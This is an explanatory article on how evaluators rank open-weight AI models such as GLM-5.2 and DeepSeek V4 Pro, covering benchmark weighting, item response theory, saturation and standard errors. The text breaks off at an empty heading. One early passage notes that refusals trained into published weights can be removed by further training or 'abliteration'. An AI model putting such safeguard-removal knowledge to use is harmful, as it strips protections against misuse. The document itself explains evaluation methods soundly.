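# Evaluating open-weight models: what release-time capability rankings can establish

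## Open-weight models, their evaluators, and the claims made at release

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Outsiders can use a closed-weight model only through a service run by the developer or a licensed host. Anthropic's Claude models and nearly all of OpenAI's GPT models are closed. Many of the strongest open-weight models of 2025 and 2026 came from three Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (maker of the Kimi models) and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI, maker of the GLM models).

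When one of these companies releases a model, government institutes and private firms test it and announce where it ranks. Some announcements give a rank, such as "the most capable open-weight model", and others give a distance from the frontier, usually in months. The frontier is the highest capability score among models in a particular group that were released by a given date. CAISI, the US government's evaluator, uses one frontier for American developers and another for Chinese ones, while other evaluators use one for closed-weight models alone, so a model can be at one frontier and well behind another.

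### What changes when a developer publishes the weights

Weights are the billions of numbers a model learns during training, and they effectively make up the model (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, has 753 billion of them, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, and uses about 40 billion for any one token (a word or piece of a word). To produce text, a program splits the prompt into tokens, puts them through a long series of multiplications with the weights, and gets a probability for each token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Running the model doesn't change the weights, so anyone who has the weights file and some fairly standard code to run it has the whole model.

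GLM-5.2 takes up about 1.5 terabytes at 16 bits per weight and about half that at 8 bits. Storing the weights at lower precision, called quantisation, makes a model cheaper to run and can change its scores. Even the 8-bit file is too big for the combined memory of five Nvidia H200 data-centre chips, so the claim that anyone can run the model holds only for people who can rent a large server.

Publishing a model's weights moves control from the developer to the user. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes what users gain. They can run the model privately without sending data to its developer, adapt it to their own tasks, and pay only for computing. They can also rely on it, since no company can change or retire their copy. Safety researchers can study the weights directly.

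A developer that releases a model's weights cannot recall the copies, and it loses most of its safeguards against misuse. Model-level safeguards are built into the weights by training the model to refuse certain requests. System-level safeguards run on the host's servers and include filters that screen requests, monitoring, and bans on abusive users. People who run the weights on their own computers have no system-level safeguards unless they add some. The trained refusals remain, but a user can often remove them by further training or by "abliteration", an edit to the weights that suppresses refusals.

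Publishing the weights also changes the evaluator's job. An evaluator tests a closed-weight model by sending prompts to the developer's service, with limited control over how that service runs the model. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the American testers downloaded the weights from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and ran them on their own cloud servers. They chose the 8-bit version because Z.ai seemed to serve it to customers. Others can later repeat such a test on exactly the same weights. But the evaluator has to get several settings right that the developer's service would otherwise handle.

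### From prompt to score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. One of the simplest that CAISI uses is OTIS-AIME 2025: 30 advanced high-school mathematics problems, each with a whole number from 0 to 999 as its answer. An invented problem of the same type would be: what remainder does $7^{2026}$ leave when divided by 1,000? (It is 649. The last three digits of the powers of 7 repeat every 20 steps, 2,026 is 6 more than a multiple of 20, and $7^6 = 117{,}649$.)

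A test program puts the problem into a prompt with instructions on the reply's format. For GLM-5.2, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai to request an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. The model generates its working, which can run to many thousands of tokens, and then its answer. The program extracts the exact answer, compares it with the answer key and records right or wrong. After all 30 problems it reports the percentage correct, so each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. Because the choice of each token is usually partly random, a model may solve a problem on one attempt and miss it on the next, so evaluators can run the set several times and average the scores.

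Mathematics problems suit this treatment because checking an answer takes one comparison, but other benchmarks need a more complex setup. The version of SWE-Bench Verified that CAISI runs has 489 real software problems from public code repositories. The model has to change the code, and its score is the share of relevant test cases that the changed code passes. A model that only turns text into text cannot open a file or run a program, so the evaluator puts it in a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated turns. For most of these tasks, CAISI uses a scaffold from Inspect, a testing package from UK AISI. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and adds the output to the text, and the model continues from there.

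This loop could go on for a long time, so evaluators set a token budget, a limit on how much text the model may read and write during one attempt. CAISI allowed GLM-5.2 the equivalent of 500,000 tokens per SWE-Bench task, with text the model reads counting for less than text it writes. ExploitBench is a public benchmark in which the model must write exploits (code that turns a software flaw into an attack) for 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. For this benchmark, the limit was 300 messages per task.

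The longest tasks are cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which a model attempts a multi-step attack. UK AISI built one called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines and a chain of 32 steps, and estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The institute gives each model ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each and averages the number of steps completed, so a model can earn a middling score without ever finishing the attack.

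Elicitation is everything evaluators do to bring out what a model can do. It consists of the prompt, settings, scaffold and budget. Elicitation matters because a model that fails a task may be unable to do it or may have been held back by the setup.

### Who tests open-weight models

CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency of the US Department of Commerce. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its new name on June 3, 2025 (Carvao, 2025). It was renamed again in the autumn of 2026, after President Trump issued an executive order to rename AI "super intelligence". *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) describes the order's effects on NASA. The centre still published as CAISI on September 17, but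 by November 24, the date of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), it had become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its job includes evaluating both American and "adversary" systems, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tracked the cyber capabilities of frontier models since 2023. Its published work on open-weight models focuses on cyberattack skills, while CAISI has also tested mathematics, science and general software engineering.

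In October 2026, Japan's AI Safety Institute, within the government-backed Information-technology Promotion Agency, published two tests of how well GLM models write exploits. The news site 日本時事新聞 covered them in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Chinese public bodies also circulate rankings, though not always from their own tests. The Beijing government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* (2026) places GLM-5.2 among the world's top open-source models based on unnamed "international comprehensive tests".

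Private evaluators often publish sooner, and some cover many more models. Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index and keeps a separate version for cyber skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses the cyber version to rank open-weight models against closed ones. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, publishes an Intelligence Index, which according to SemiAnalysis had a score for GLM-5.3 by August 18, 2026, four days after the model's release. The security firm Irregular runs multi-stage simulated attacks, and AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the firm tested GLM-5.3 on 13 of them.

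Developers also test their own models and their competitors'. Z.ai publishes benchmark results with its releases. Anthropic, which sells closed-weight models, published *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), an analysis of its rival's model.

The main public evaluations by government institutes between September 2025 and December 2026, by date of publication, were these:

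- September 30, 2025: CAISI on DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.
- December 12, 2025: CAISI on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, which had come out on November 6.
- May 1, 2026: CAISI on DeepSeek V4 Pro, after tests in April.
- July 17, 2026: CAISI on Z.ai's GLM-5.2.
- July 2026: UK AISI on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber skills only.
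- July 23, 2026: both institutes on Kimi K3, cyber skills only, in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, while the weights were still unpublished.
- September 17, 2026: CAISI on Z.ai's GLM-5.3, cyber skills only.
- October 2 and October 30, 2026: Japan's AI Safety Institute on GLM-5.2 and then GLM-5.3, exploit writing only.
- December 8, 2026: UK AISI on Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, cyber ranges, in AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*.

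In this list, "release" can mean either the day a model becomes available to users or the day its weights are published. Z.ai offered GLM-5.3 through its own service on August 14 and said the weights would follow two weeks later. Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to users on July 16, with the weights due by July 27.

### One sentence and what it needs

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. CAISI finished its assessment on July 8 and published it on July 17. The first finding in CAISI's summary is that the model "was probably the most capable open-weight AI model when it was released".

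Z.ai had made a narrower claim, that its GLM-5.2 was the strongest "open-source" model on standard coding benchmarks. (Developers often call a model "open-source" if its weights are public, although the stricter sense also covers the means of making the model, such as its training code.) CAISI's claim is about capability in general. It is qualified with "probably" and applies to one moment, so a better model in August would not make it false. Still, the tests support it only if four things are true.

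1. The tests measure capability, and it is possible to combine them into one order. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in four capability domains: cyber, software engineering, science and knowledge, and mathematics. Where one model does better at mathematics and another at software, a single first place depends on some rule for weighing the two.

2. GLM-5.2's lead over every rival, on the stated date, is larger than the error. Any score comes from a limited number of tasks and attempts, and a second run with different tasks would give a somewhat different number. "Every rival" means every open-weight model that was out by then, including any that CAISI did not test.

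3. Earlier exposure to the tasks has not inflated any of the scores. Evaluators call such exposure contamination. It can happen in training, if the problems and answers of a public benchmark are among the text that the model learned from, or during the test itself, if a model with internet access looks up the solution. One defence is a held-out benchmark, whose tasks nobody has published. CAISI has one for software engineering, PortBench, in which a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language.

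4. The evaluator tested all the models under comparable conditions. This covers the elicitation, but also numerical precision and safeguards, since a model that refuses a task gets the same zero as a model that cannot do it.

If one of the four fails, GLM-5.2 may still have been the best open-weight model in June 2026, but the tests would no longer be a good reason to think so.

Readers then tend to draw two further conclusions. One is that open-weight models, or Chinese ones, are about six months behind. CAISI adds that GLM-5.2's overall capabilities resemble those of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, and the two were released about six months apart. This interval is the lag, the time between a model's release and the earlier release of a frontier model that scored about the same. Using one pair of models to estimate how far a whole group trails, or when it will catch up, requires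 an assumption about how fast both sides are improving.

The other conclusion is about danger. Even if the best model that anyone can download writes exploits as well as a closed-weight model did some months ago, a benchmark alone can't show that attackers everywhere have just acquired that model's abilities without its safeguards. That also depends on factors the benchmark leaves out, including how well real networks are defended, what an attack costs to run, and how much the attackers could do before.

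## "Most capable": how many test scores become one rank

CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 on eight benchmarks in four domains. The table gives the model's scores, in per cent, beside those of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, DeepSeek V3.1 and Anthropic's closed-weight Claude Opus 4.

| Domain | Benchmark | Kimi K2 Thinking | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
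| Cyber | CVE-Bench | 50.5 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 66.7 |
| Cyber | Cybench | 40.0 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 46.9 |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 56.2 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 66.7 |
| Science and knowledge | MMLU-Pro | 89.3 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 90.2 |
| Science and knowledge | MMMLU | 83.2 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 83.8 |
| Science and knowledge | GPQA | 83.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 78.8 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 93.1 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 82.2 |
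| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 84.3 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 66.7 |

Calling one of these models "more capable" than another could mean that it scores higher on every test, that it has a higher weighted average score, or that it has more of some underlying ability that the tests measure.

The strictest meaning of "most capable" is dominance. One model dominates another if it scores at least as high on every benchmark and higher on at least one. Kimi K2 Thinking dominates DeepSeek V3.1, with seven wins and a tie on Cybench, and also dominates the two older DeepSeek models that CAISI tested. CAISI concluded that Kimi was the most capable Chinese model at its release. Anyone who accepts the eight tests has to rank Kimi above these three rivals, without needing a formula to combine the scores.

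Kimi beats gpt-oss on seven of the eight benchmarks but loses on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, by 40.0 to 49.5. CAISI still found that Kimi had moved the open-weight frontier forward, and that finding depends on some way of weighing the loss against the wins.

A weighted average does this. With a quarter of the weight on each domain, Kimi averages 68.9 and gpt-oss 61.0. Only a large change in the weights would reverse this order. If the other seven benchmarks share the remaining weight equally, Cybench has to count for about half of the total for gpt-oss to match Kimi. The order of Kimi and Opus 4 is much more sensitive to the weights. Opus 4 leads by 70.6 to 68.9 when the domains count equally, but Kimi leads by 71.1 to 71.0 if mathematics counts for a third of the total instead of a quarter.

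The remaining meaning treats scores as evidence of an ability that nobody can observe directly. A student who gets 60% on a hard exam may be better than one who gets 80% on an easy exam, and a statistical model can determine whether that is so if enough other students took both exams. CAISI used this approach for its overall ratings of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2.

### CAISI's scale

Item response theory (IRT) comes from educational testing. It estimates the ability of test takers and the difficulty of questions from one table of right and wrong answers. CAISI treats AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. Each AI model $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$, each task $j$ has a difficulty $\delta_j$, and the probability that the model solves the task is

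$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

If ability equals difficulty, the model solves the task half the time. A fitting program estimates both from the observed table by searching for the values that best reproduce it, so a task that few models solve gets a high $\delta$, and a model that solves such tasks gets a high $\theta$. For its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI fitted 35 models and 16 benchmarks. It gave equal weight to each of five domains and to each benchmark within a domain, so a benchmark alone in its domain counts for more than one that shares its domain with two others.

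The numbers are easier to read as odds, meaning the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. Under the formula a model's odds on a task are $e^{\theta_i - \delta_j}$. Dividing one model's odds by another's on the same task cancels the difficulty, so the gap between two models is a single odds ratio that holds for every task. CAISI stretches the scale until 400 points equal tenfold odds, the convention of Elo ratings in chess. For ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$,

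$$\frac{\text{odds}_A}{\text{odds}_B} = 10^{(R_A - R_B)/400}.$$

In the DeepSeek V4 Pro report, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has a rating of 1260 and V4 has 800, each give or take 28. The 460-point gap means an odds ratio of $10^{1.15}$, or about 14. If V4 solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 and GPT-5.5's are about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time ($14/15$). For a task that V4 solves one time in ten, GPT-5.5's expected success rate is about 61%.

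These percentages apply to single tasks, and benchmark totals usually differ by less. On SWE-Bench Verified, V4 scored 74% and GPT-5.5 81%, an odds ratio of only 1.5. This is partly because a benchmark includes tasks that both models nearly always solve and tasks that neither can solve, which brings their totals closer. But the gap between the two models may also be smaller in software than elsewhere, and a scale with one number per model can't show that difference.

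A specialist therefore gets a compromise rating, too low for its speciality and too high for everything else. V4 outscored Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on all three of CAISI's mathematics benchmarks (97 to 92, 96 to 95 and 96 to 94) but trailed badly in cyber (32 to 46) and abstract reasoning (46 to 63). Their overall ratings, 800 for V4 and 999 for Opus 4.6, imply that Opus 4.6 has about three times V4's odds of solving any task, including the mathematics problems on which V4 did better. CAISI partly addresses this by fitting a separate scale to the cyber benchmarks. GLM-5.2 is level with GPT-5.2 on the overall scale, but with the newer Opus 4.6 on the cyber scale.

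Psychometricians call the formula the one-parameter model because it describes each task by a single number, its difficulty. It assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply. In practice, some tasks are ambiguously worded or can be solved by a lucky guess, so their results are weak evidence of which model is better. The formula also lets a very weak model's chance of success fall toward zero, although blind guessing gets a quarter of four-option questions right. More elaborate IRT models add parameters for sharpness and guessing. CAISI chose the one-parameter model because it is simple and predicts well.

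The simple model also has a property that matters a great deal for rankings. Suppose that several AI models attempt the same tasks, and that the fit uses the standard method, maximum likelihood. Then at the best fit each model's weighted score must equal the score that the formula expects:

$$\sum_j w_j x_{ij} = \sum_j w_j\, \sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j),$$

where $x_{ij}$ is 1 for a solved task and 0 for a failed one, and $w_j$ is the task's weight. The right-hand side rises with $\theta_i$, so the model with the higher weighted score always gets the higher ability. In other words, ranking by estimated ability and ranking by weighted average give the same order. IRT adds a common scale and a way to place models that took different tests. It doesn't relieve anyone of choosing the weights.

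### When the weights decide the order

Take two invented models, A and B, and two domains with one benchmark each.

| | Cyber | Mathematics | Equal weights | Mathematics counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 80 | 70.0 | 73.3 |
| Model B | 45 | 90 | 67.5 | 75.0 |

Model A ranks as more capable with equal weights, but model B does if mathematics counts double. An evaluator can make this change without announcing new weights. Suppose they average two benchmarks equally, one of them in mathematics, and then add a second mathematics test on which each model gets the same score as on the first. Mathematics now makes up two thirds of the total instead of half.

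CAISI's equal weights per domain prevent this accident, but CAISI also chooses which domains to include. Its May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro had abstract reasoning as a fifth domain. The July assessment of GLM-5.2 dropped it, and the appendix describing the July fit gives no weights. With equal domain weights, leaving abstract reasoning out of the nine benchmark scores CAISI published in May cuts Opus 4.6's lead over V4 from 7.7 points to 5.3. The order of those two models doesn't change, but a closer pair might switch places.

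*BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) measured how often the choice of benchmark weights changes which model ranks first. The study took 4,576 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models on six benchmarks, and drew 10,000 random sets of weights. The top model changed in 38% of the draws, and 23 different models reached first place at least once. Even with weights close to equal, the top model changed in 12% of the draws. The model that led under equal weights ranked 441st in mathematics.

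The six benchmarks are weighted equally, but some nearly duplicate one another. BBH and MMLU-Pro rank the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96, so whatever they both measure counts twice. To measure this overlap, Sha and Zhao split the variation in scores into independent directions with shares $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \ldots$ and computed $1/\sum_i \lambda_i^2$. The result can range from 1, for six copies of one benchmark, to 6, for six unrelated benchmarks, and for the leaderboard it is 1.7. When they removed MMLU-Pro, which adds almost nothing to the other five, most of the top ten stayed there, but the leader fell to fourth.

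This leaderboard is close to a worst case because it has thousands of entries, many of them slight variations on the same few models, with scores bunched near the top. *FinTrace* (2026), a benchmark of how models use software tools in long financial tasks, ranked only 13 models on nine measures. Its ranking barely changed when its makers left out any one measure or regrouped them, and the same three models stayed on top. Weights matter when the leading models have similar overall scores but different strengths.

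An evaluator can also rank models by "mean win rate", which measures how often each model beats each rival, task by task, instead of averaging scores. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) found that this method makes it harder to climb a leaderboard by training for selected tasks. But a few well-chosen improvements could still be enough for a model already near the top to climb further under any of the rules studied.

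A set of weights can only be correct for a particular purpose. A bank that wants to automate bookkeeping and an agency that worries about cyberattacks should weigh the same scores differently. Artificial Analysis takes a similar approach in its indices for single professions, weighting capabilities by how often they occur in the real work of a field, according to its *Capability Indexes Methodology*. Its finance and accounting index gives 30% to multi-step office tasks and 25% to business knowledge. If a ranking calls a model "most capable" without naming a purpose, the result depends on whatever weights the evaluator chose.

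### How Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis build their indices

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index also estimates an underlying ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which uses whole benchmarks where CAISI uses single tasks:

$$\text{score}(m, b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big).$$

$C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, and $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$. The extra parameter, the slope $\alpha_b$, allows benchmarks to differ in sharpness, which CAISI assumes is equal. With a steep slope, scores rise from near 0% to near 100% over a narrow range of capability, while a benchmark with a shallow slope separates models over a wide range, but less finely.

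Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four fifths of the table was empty. The fit handles the gaps by using the benchmarks that models have in common. If one model has scores on benchmarks X and Y and another has scores on Y and Z, their results on Y connect X to Z. This lets Epoch AI compare models that share no benchmarks, even models released years apart. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

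A single number per model worked fairly well, with the fit explaining about 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. The errors had a pattern, though. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test of recognising places from images, where Google's Gemini models did better than predicted. Ho and colleagues also note that, because the method uses benchmark totals, arbitrarily splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without changing the questions or answers. Epoch AI adds that a highly specialised model can be very capable in its own field and still get a low index score.

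Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index as a weighted average of nine evaluations, so the index doesn't estimate an underlying ability. The evaluations fall into four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), each weighted 25%. The firm sets the weights within each category by hand. For instance, a test of multi-week office projects makes up 15% of the whole index, while a test of questions about long documents makes up 5%.

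This makes the index easy to check and its value judgements visible. For example, five per cent of the index rewards a low "hallucination rate", so a model that always guesses when it lacks the answer can score up to five points lower than an otherwise equal model that declines to answer. Whether such caution should count as "intelligence" is debatable, and CAISI's scale has no such component.

The single number can also hide large differences between categories. Raschka, who publishes model profiles, gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which has an index score of 26.0 but scores 40.6 in knowledge work, 31.7 in the general category, 18.9 in coding and 13.0 in science.

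### Whether the tests measure capability

All of these methods combine scores, and the result measures capability only if the scores do. This depends on their construct validity, the degree to which a test score is evidence about what the test is supposed to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. Of these papers, 78% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. About 53% offered some evidence that the benchmark measured its target. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

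One of their examples is AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. It bans calculators, so its problem writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's success on such problems would not predict how well it handles larger numbers. CAISI's mathematics domain consists of three sets of high-school competition problems, one of them in the style of AIME. A high score there is good evidence of skill at competition problems with short answers, but much weaker evidence of skill at proofs, research mathematics or an engineer's calculations, even though the overall scale counts it as "mathematics".

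*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six explanations of how more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard answered benchmark questions, including one general ability, a separate ability for each benchmark, and a combination of the two. General ability alone predicted answers fairly well. Given one correct and one wrong answer that had not been used in the fitting, it would rate the correct one as more likely to be right about 90% of the time. The combination would do so about 95% of the time, and it had the smallest prediction errors of the six. The scores therefore seem to reflect both a general ability and skills specific to each benchmark.

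They also found a problem with every account they tried. IRT assumes that once a model's ability is known, its success on one task doesn't help predict its success on another. In the leaderboard data, some questions were still correlated after the fit controlled for ability. Ten questions that share a trick give less information than ten unrelated ones, so error bars calculated as if the questions were unrelated are too narrow.

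The best argument for a single number is that benchmarks agree with one another surprisingly well. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and 0.68 between those in different categories, such as mathematics and coding. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compared Epoch AI's index with a capability measure built from different benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions. The two should not agree so well if the choice of tests were as arbitrary as critics fear.

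This argument is strong for broad comparisons but much weaker for deciding which model ranks first at release. Epoch AI itself notes that the correlations depend on how far apart the models were released. Almost any test will put a 2019 model and a 2025 model in the same order. A release-time ranking compares models released within months of one another, and the agreement between tests can disappear over such short gaps. Sha and Zhao found a correlation of about +0.5 between a mathematics benchmark and a reasoning benchmark across all 4,576 models. In a subset of 188 mostly well-known models, it was −0.64, so models that were better at one tended to be worse at the other.

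They also proved what this does to any combined score. If two benchmarks have correlation $\rho$, no positive weights can make the combination correlate with both by more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}.$$

For $\rho = -0.64$ the limit is 0.42, so within that subset even the best composite of the two predicts at least one of them poorly.

Some evidence suggests that the strongest models differ more in their profiles than the models just below them. In Sha and Zhao's data, the effective number of independent directions fell to 1.4 among upper-middle models and rose again to about 2.5 among the best. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports a similar change over time. One general component explained 92% of the variation in four benchmarks for models from 2023 and early 2024, and 64% after reasoning models arrived in late 2024. But the later figure comes from only four models,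 which can differ in at most three independent directions, so the first component would explain at least a third of the variation whatever the scores were.

How well a high rank predicts performance outside the tests depends on why scores on different benchmarks rise together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible explanations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves everything, and the top-rated model is probably also the best at tasks that nobody has tested. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and scores rise together because developers invest in all of them, so a reader can rely on the rank only for tasks like those in the benchmarks. Epoch AI found one component that accounts for about half of the variation in scores. It also found a weaker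 one, which it calls "Claudiness" because models that score high on it are good at computer-based office tasks but worse at vision and mathematics, as Claude models tended to be. Epoch AI considers this slight evidence for the contingent world.

### Benchmarks that everyone passes

A benchmark is saturated once the leading models all score near its ceiling. Krakauer measures saturation by the spread of scores among models from the same period. As the spread approaches zero, the benchmark no longer distinguishes them. In CAISI's Kimi K2 Thinking evaluation, the seven models' scores ranged from 16.7 to 73.5 on Cybench but only from 85.5 to 90.2 on MMLU-Pro. Cybench therefore affects the ranking far more than MMLU-Pro when the scores are averaged with equal weights.

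A saturated test contributes little information about ability. Under the one-parameter IRT model, a task that a model solves with probability $p$ gives $p(1-p)$ units of information about that model's ability. This is 0.25 for a task it solves half the time and about 0.02 for one it solves 98% of the time. Thirty problems at 98%, roughly the position of a leading model on OTIS-AIME 2025, therefore give about as much information as two or three problems at 50%. One chance error or one faulty answer key can then determine which model ranks higher.

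By July 2026, all five models in CAISI's table, including GLM-5.2, scored above 90% on four of the nine benchmarks in the GLM-5.2 assessment. These were GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and all three mathematics sets. If the four domains are weighted equally, and the benchmarks within each domain share its weight equally, these four benchmarks carry three eighths of the weight but barely distinguish the leading models. The order therefore depends mostly on the cyber and software benchmarks and the other science benchmark.

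The highest achievable score on a benchmark isn't always clear, because errors in the answer key can hold it below 100%. A plateau at 92% might mean that models have already answered all the questions with correct keys, or that the remaining questions are hard. Krakauer's curve for GPQA Diamond levelled off at 92%, but within weeks CAISI reported 96% for GPT-5.5.

The usual remedy is to replace the tests. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* describes how version 4.0 of that index moved from saturated knowledge benchmarks to harder business tasks. In August 2026 GLM-5.3 scored 60 on version 4.1.1, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. Version 5.0.1 has since dropped five of the nine tests behind that score, including GPQA Diamond, and updated the other four, so a score of 60 doesn't mean the same thing on both versions. CAISI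 and Epoch AI can keep a single scale through such changes by using models scored on both the old and new tests to link them. This works only if the old and new tests measure the same ability, and there is less reason to believe they do when weeks of simulated office work replace multiple-choice science questions.

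## "When it was released": first among which models, on what date, by how much

CAISI's table of capability results for GLM-5.2 includes one other open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and three closed-weight American models. Ranking first among open-weight models in this table therefore means only scoring higher than one other model.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap | Gap in combined standard errors |
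|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (cyber) | 21.4 ± 0.9 | no score | | |
| CTF-Archive (cyber) | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 32, partly estimated | +7.3 | |
| PortBench (software) | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 43.8 ± 5.4 | −2.1 | −0.3 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 73.6 ± 2.8 | +1.7 | +0.5 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 74.5 ± 3.1 | 73.5 ± 3.1 | +1.0 | +0.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 90.4 ± 2.1 | +1.0 | +0.3 |
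| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 98.6 ± 0.8 | 97.1 ± 1.2 | +1.5 | +1.0 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 95.5 ± 1.4 | 96.4 ± 1.3 | −0.9 | −0.5 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 97.8 ± 1.0 | 95.7 ± 1.3 | +2.1 | +1.3 |

The number after each ± is a standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and the average that many repetitions would give. If two scores have standard errors $a$ and $b$, the standard error of the gap between them is $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$. By a common convention, a gap counts as established once it is about twice its standard error.

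GLM-5.2 leads V4 on six of the eight benchmarks that have scores for both, and trails on PortBench and PUMaC. That isn't a striking record, since eight flips of a fair coin give at least six heads about one time in seven. No gap between two directly measured scores exceeds 1.3 combined standard errors. On GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, the scores correspond to 181 correct answers for GLM-5.2 and 179 for V4. The test would need more than 6,000 questions to establish a one-point gap at this level of accuracy from total scores alone.

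The biggest gap is on CTF-Archive, a set of hacking challenges, but CAISI had V4's results for only a subset of the challenges and used item response theory to estimate its score on the full set. If that estimate were as precise as GLM-5.2's score, the gap would be 1.8 combined standard errors, but an estimate from part of a test is presumably less precise.

### What the small gaps add up to

Several small leads can together be good evidence even if each is weak. One way to pool them is to average the gaps within each domain, then weight the domains equally. GLM-5.2 is behind by 0.2 points in software and ahead by 1.0 in science and 0.9 in mathematics. Its average lead is 0.6 points, with a standard error of 1.6. Someone who started with no opinion about which model was better should now think there is about a 64% chance that it is GLM-5.2.

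Adding CTF-Archive as the cyber domain raises GLM-5.2's average lead over V4 to 2.3 points and the probability that it is ahead to about 92%, if V4's imputed score is as precise as GLM-5.2's. If V4's standard error is twice as large, the probability is about 87%. So most of the evidence in the table that GLM-5.2 beats V4 comes from the cyber domain, where one of V4's scores is partly estimated and another is missing.

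CAISI's overall fit uses 15 benchmarks, the nine above and six older ones, such as Humanity's Last Exam and Cybench, although the table has no GLM-5.2 scores on the older six. In CAISI's May report, V4's overall rating was 800, plus or minus 28. If GLM-5.2's rating is about as precise and the two errors are independent, the ratings have to be about 40 points apart before the difference exceeds its margin of error. Forty points is an odds ratio of 1.26, so on tasks that V4 solves half the time, GLM-5.2 would have to succeed about 56% of the time.

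CAISI could also learn more from the same tests by comparing the models task by task. Suppose two models attempt the same 200 tasks. Both solve 150, both fail 30, model A alone solves 14, and model B alone solves 6. Their scores are 82% and 78%. If an evaluator treats the scores as independent, the gap of 4 points is only 1.0 combined standard errors. A paired test uses only the 20 tasks on which the models differ, because the other 180 give no evidence about which model is better. It puts the gap at 1.8 standard errors.

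Pairing helps because hard tasks tend to be hard for both models, so some of the luck in task selection cancels out. It requires both models' results on every task, which the published table doesn't include. CAISI has these results, because its IRT fit uses them. If the correlation between the two models' errors were 0.5, GLM-5.2's lead on SMT 2025 would rise from 1.3 standard errors to 1.8, which is still less than two.

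### What the standard errors leave out

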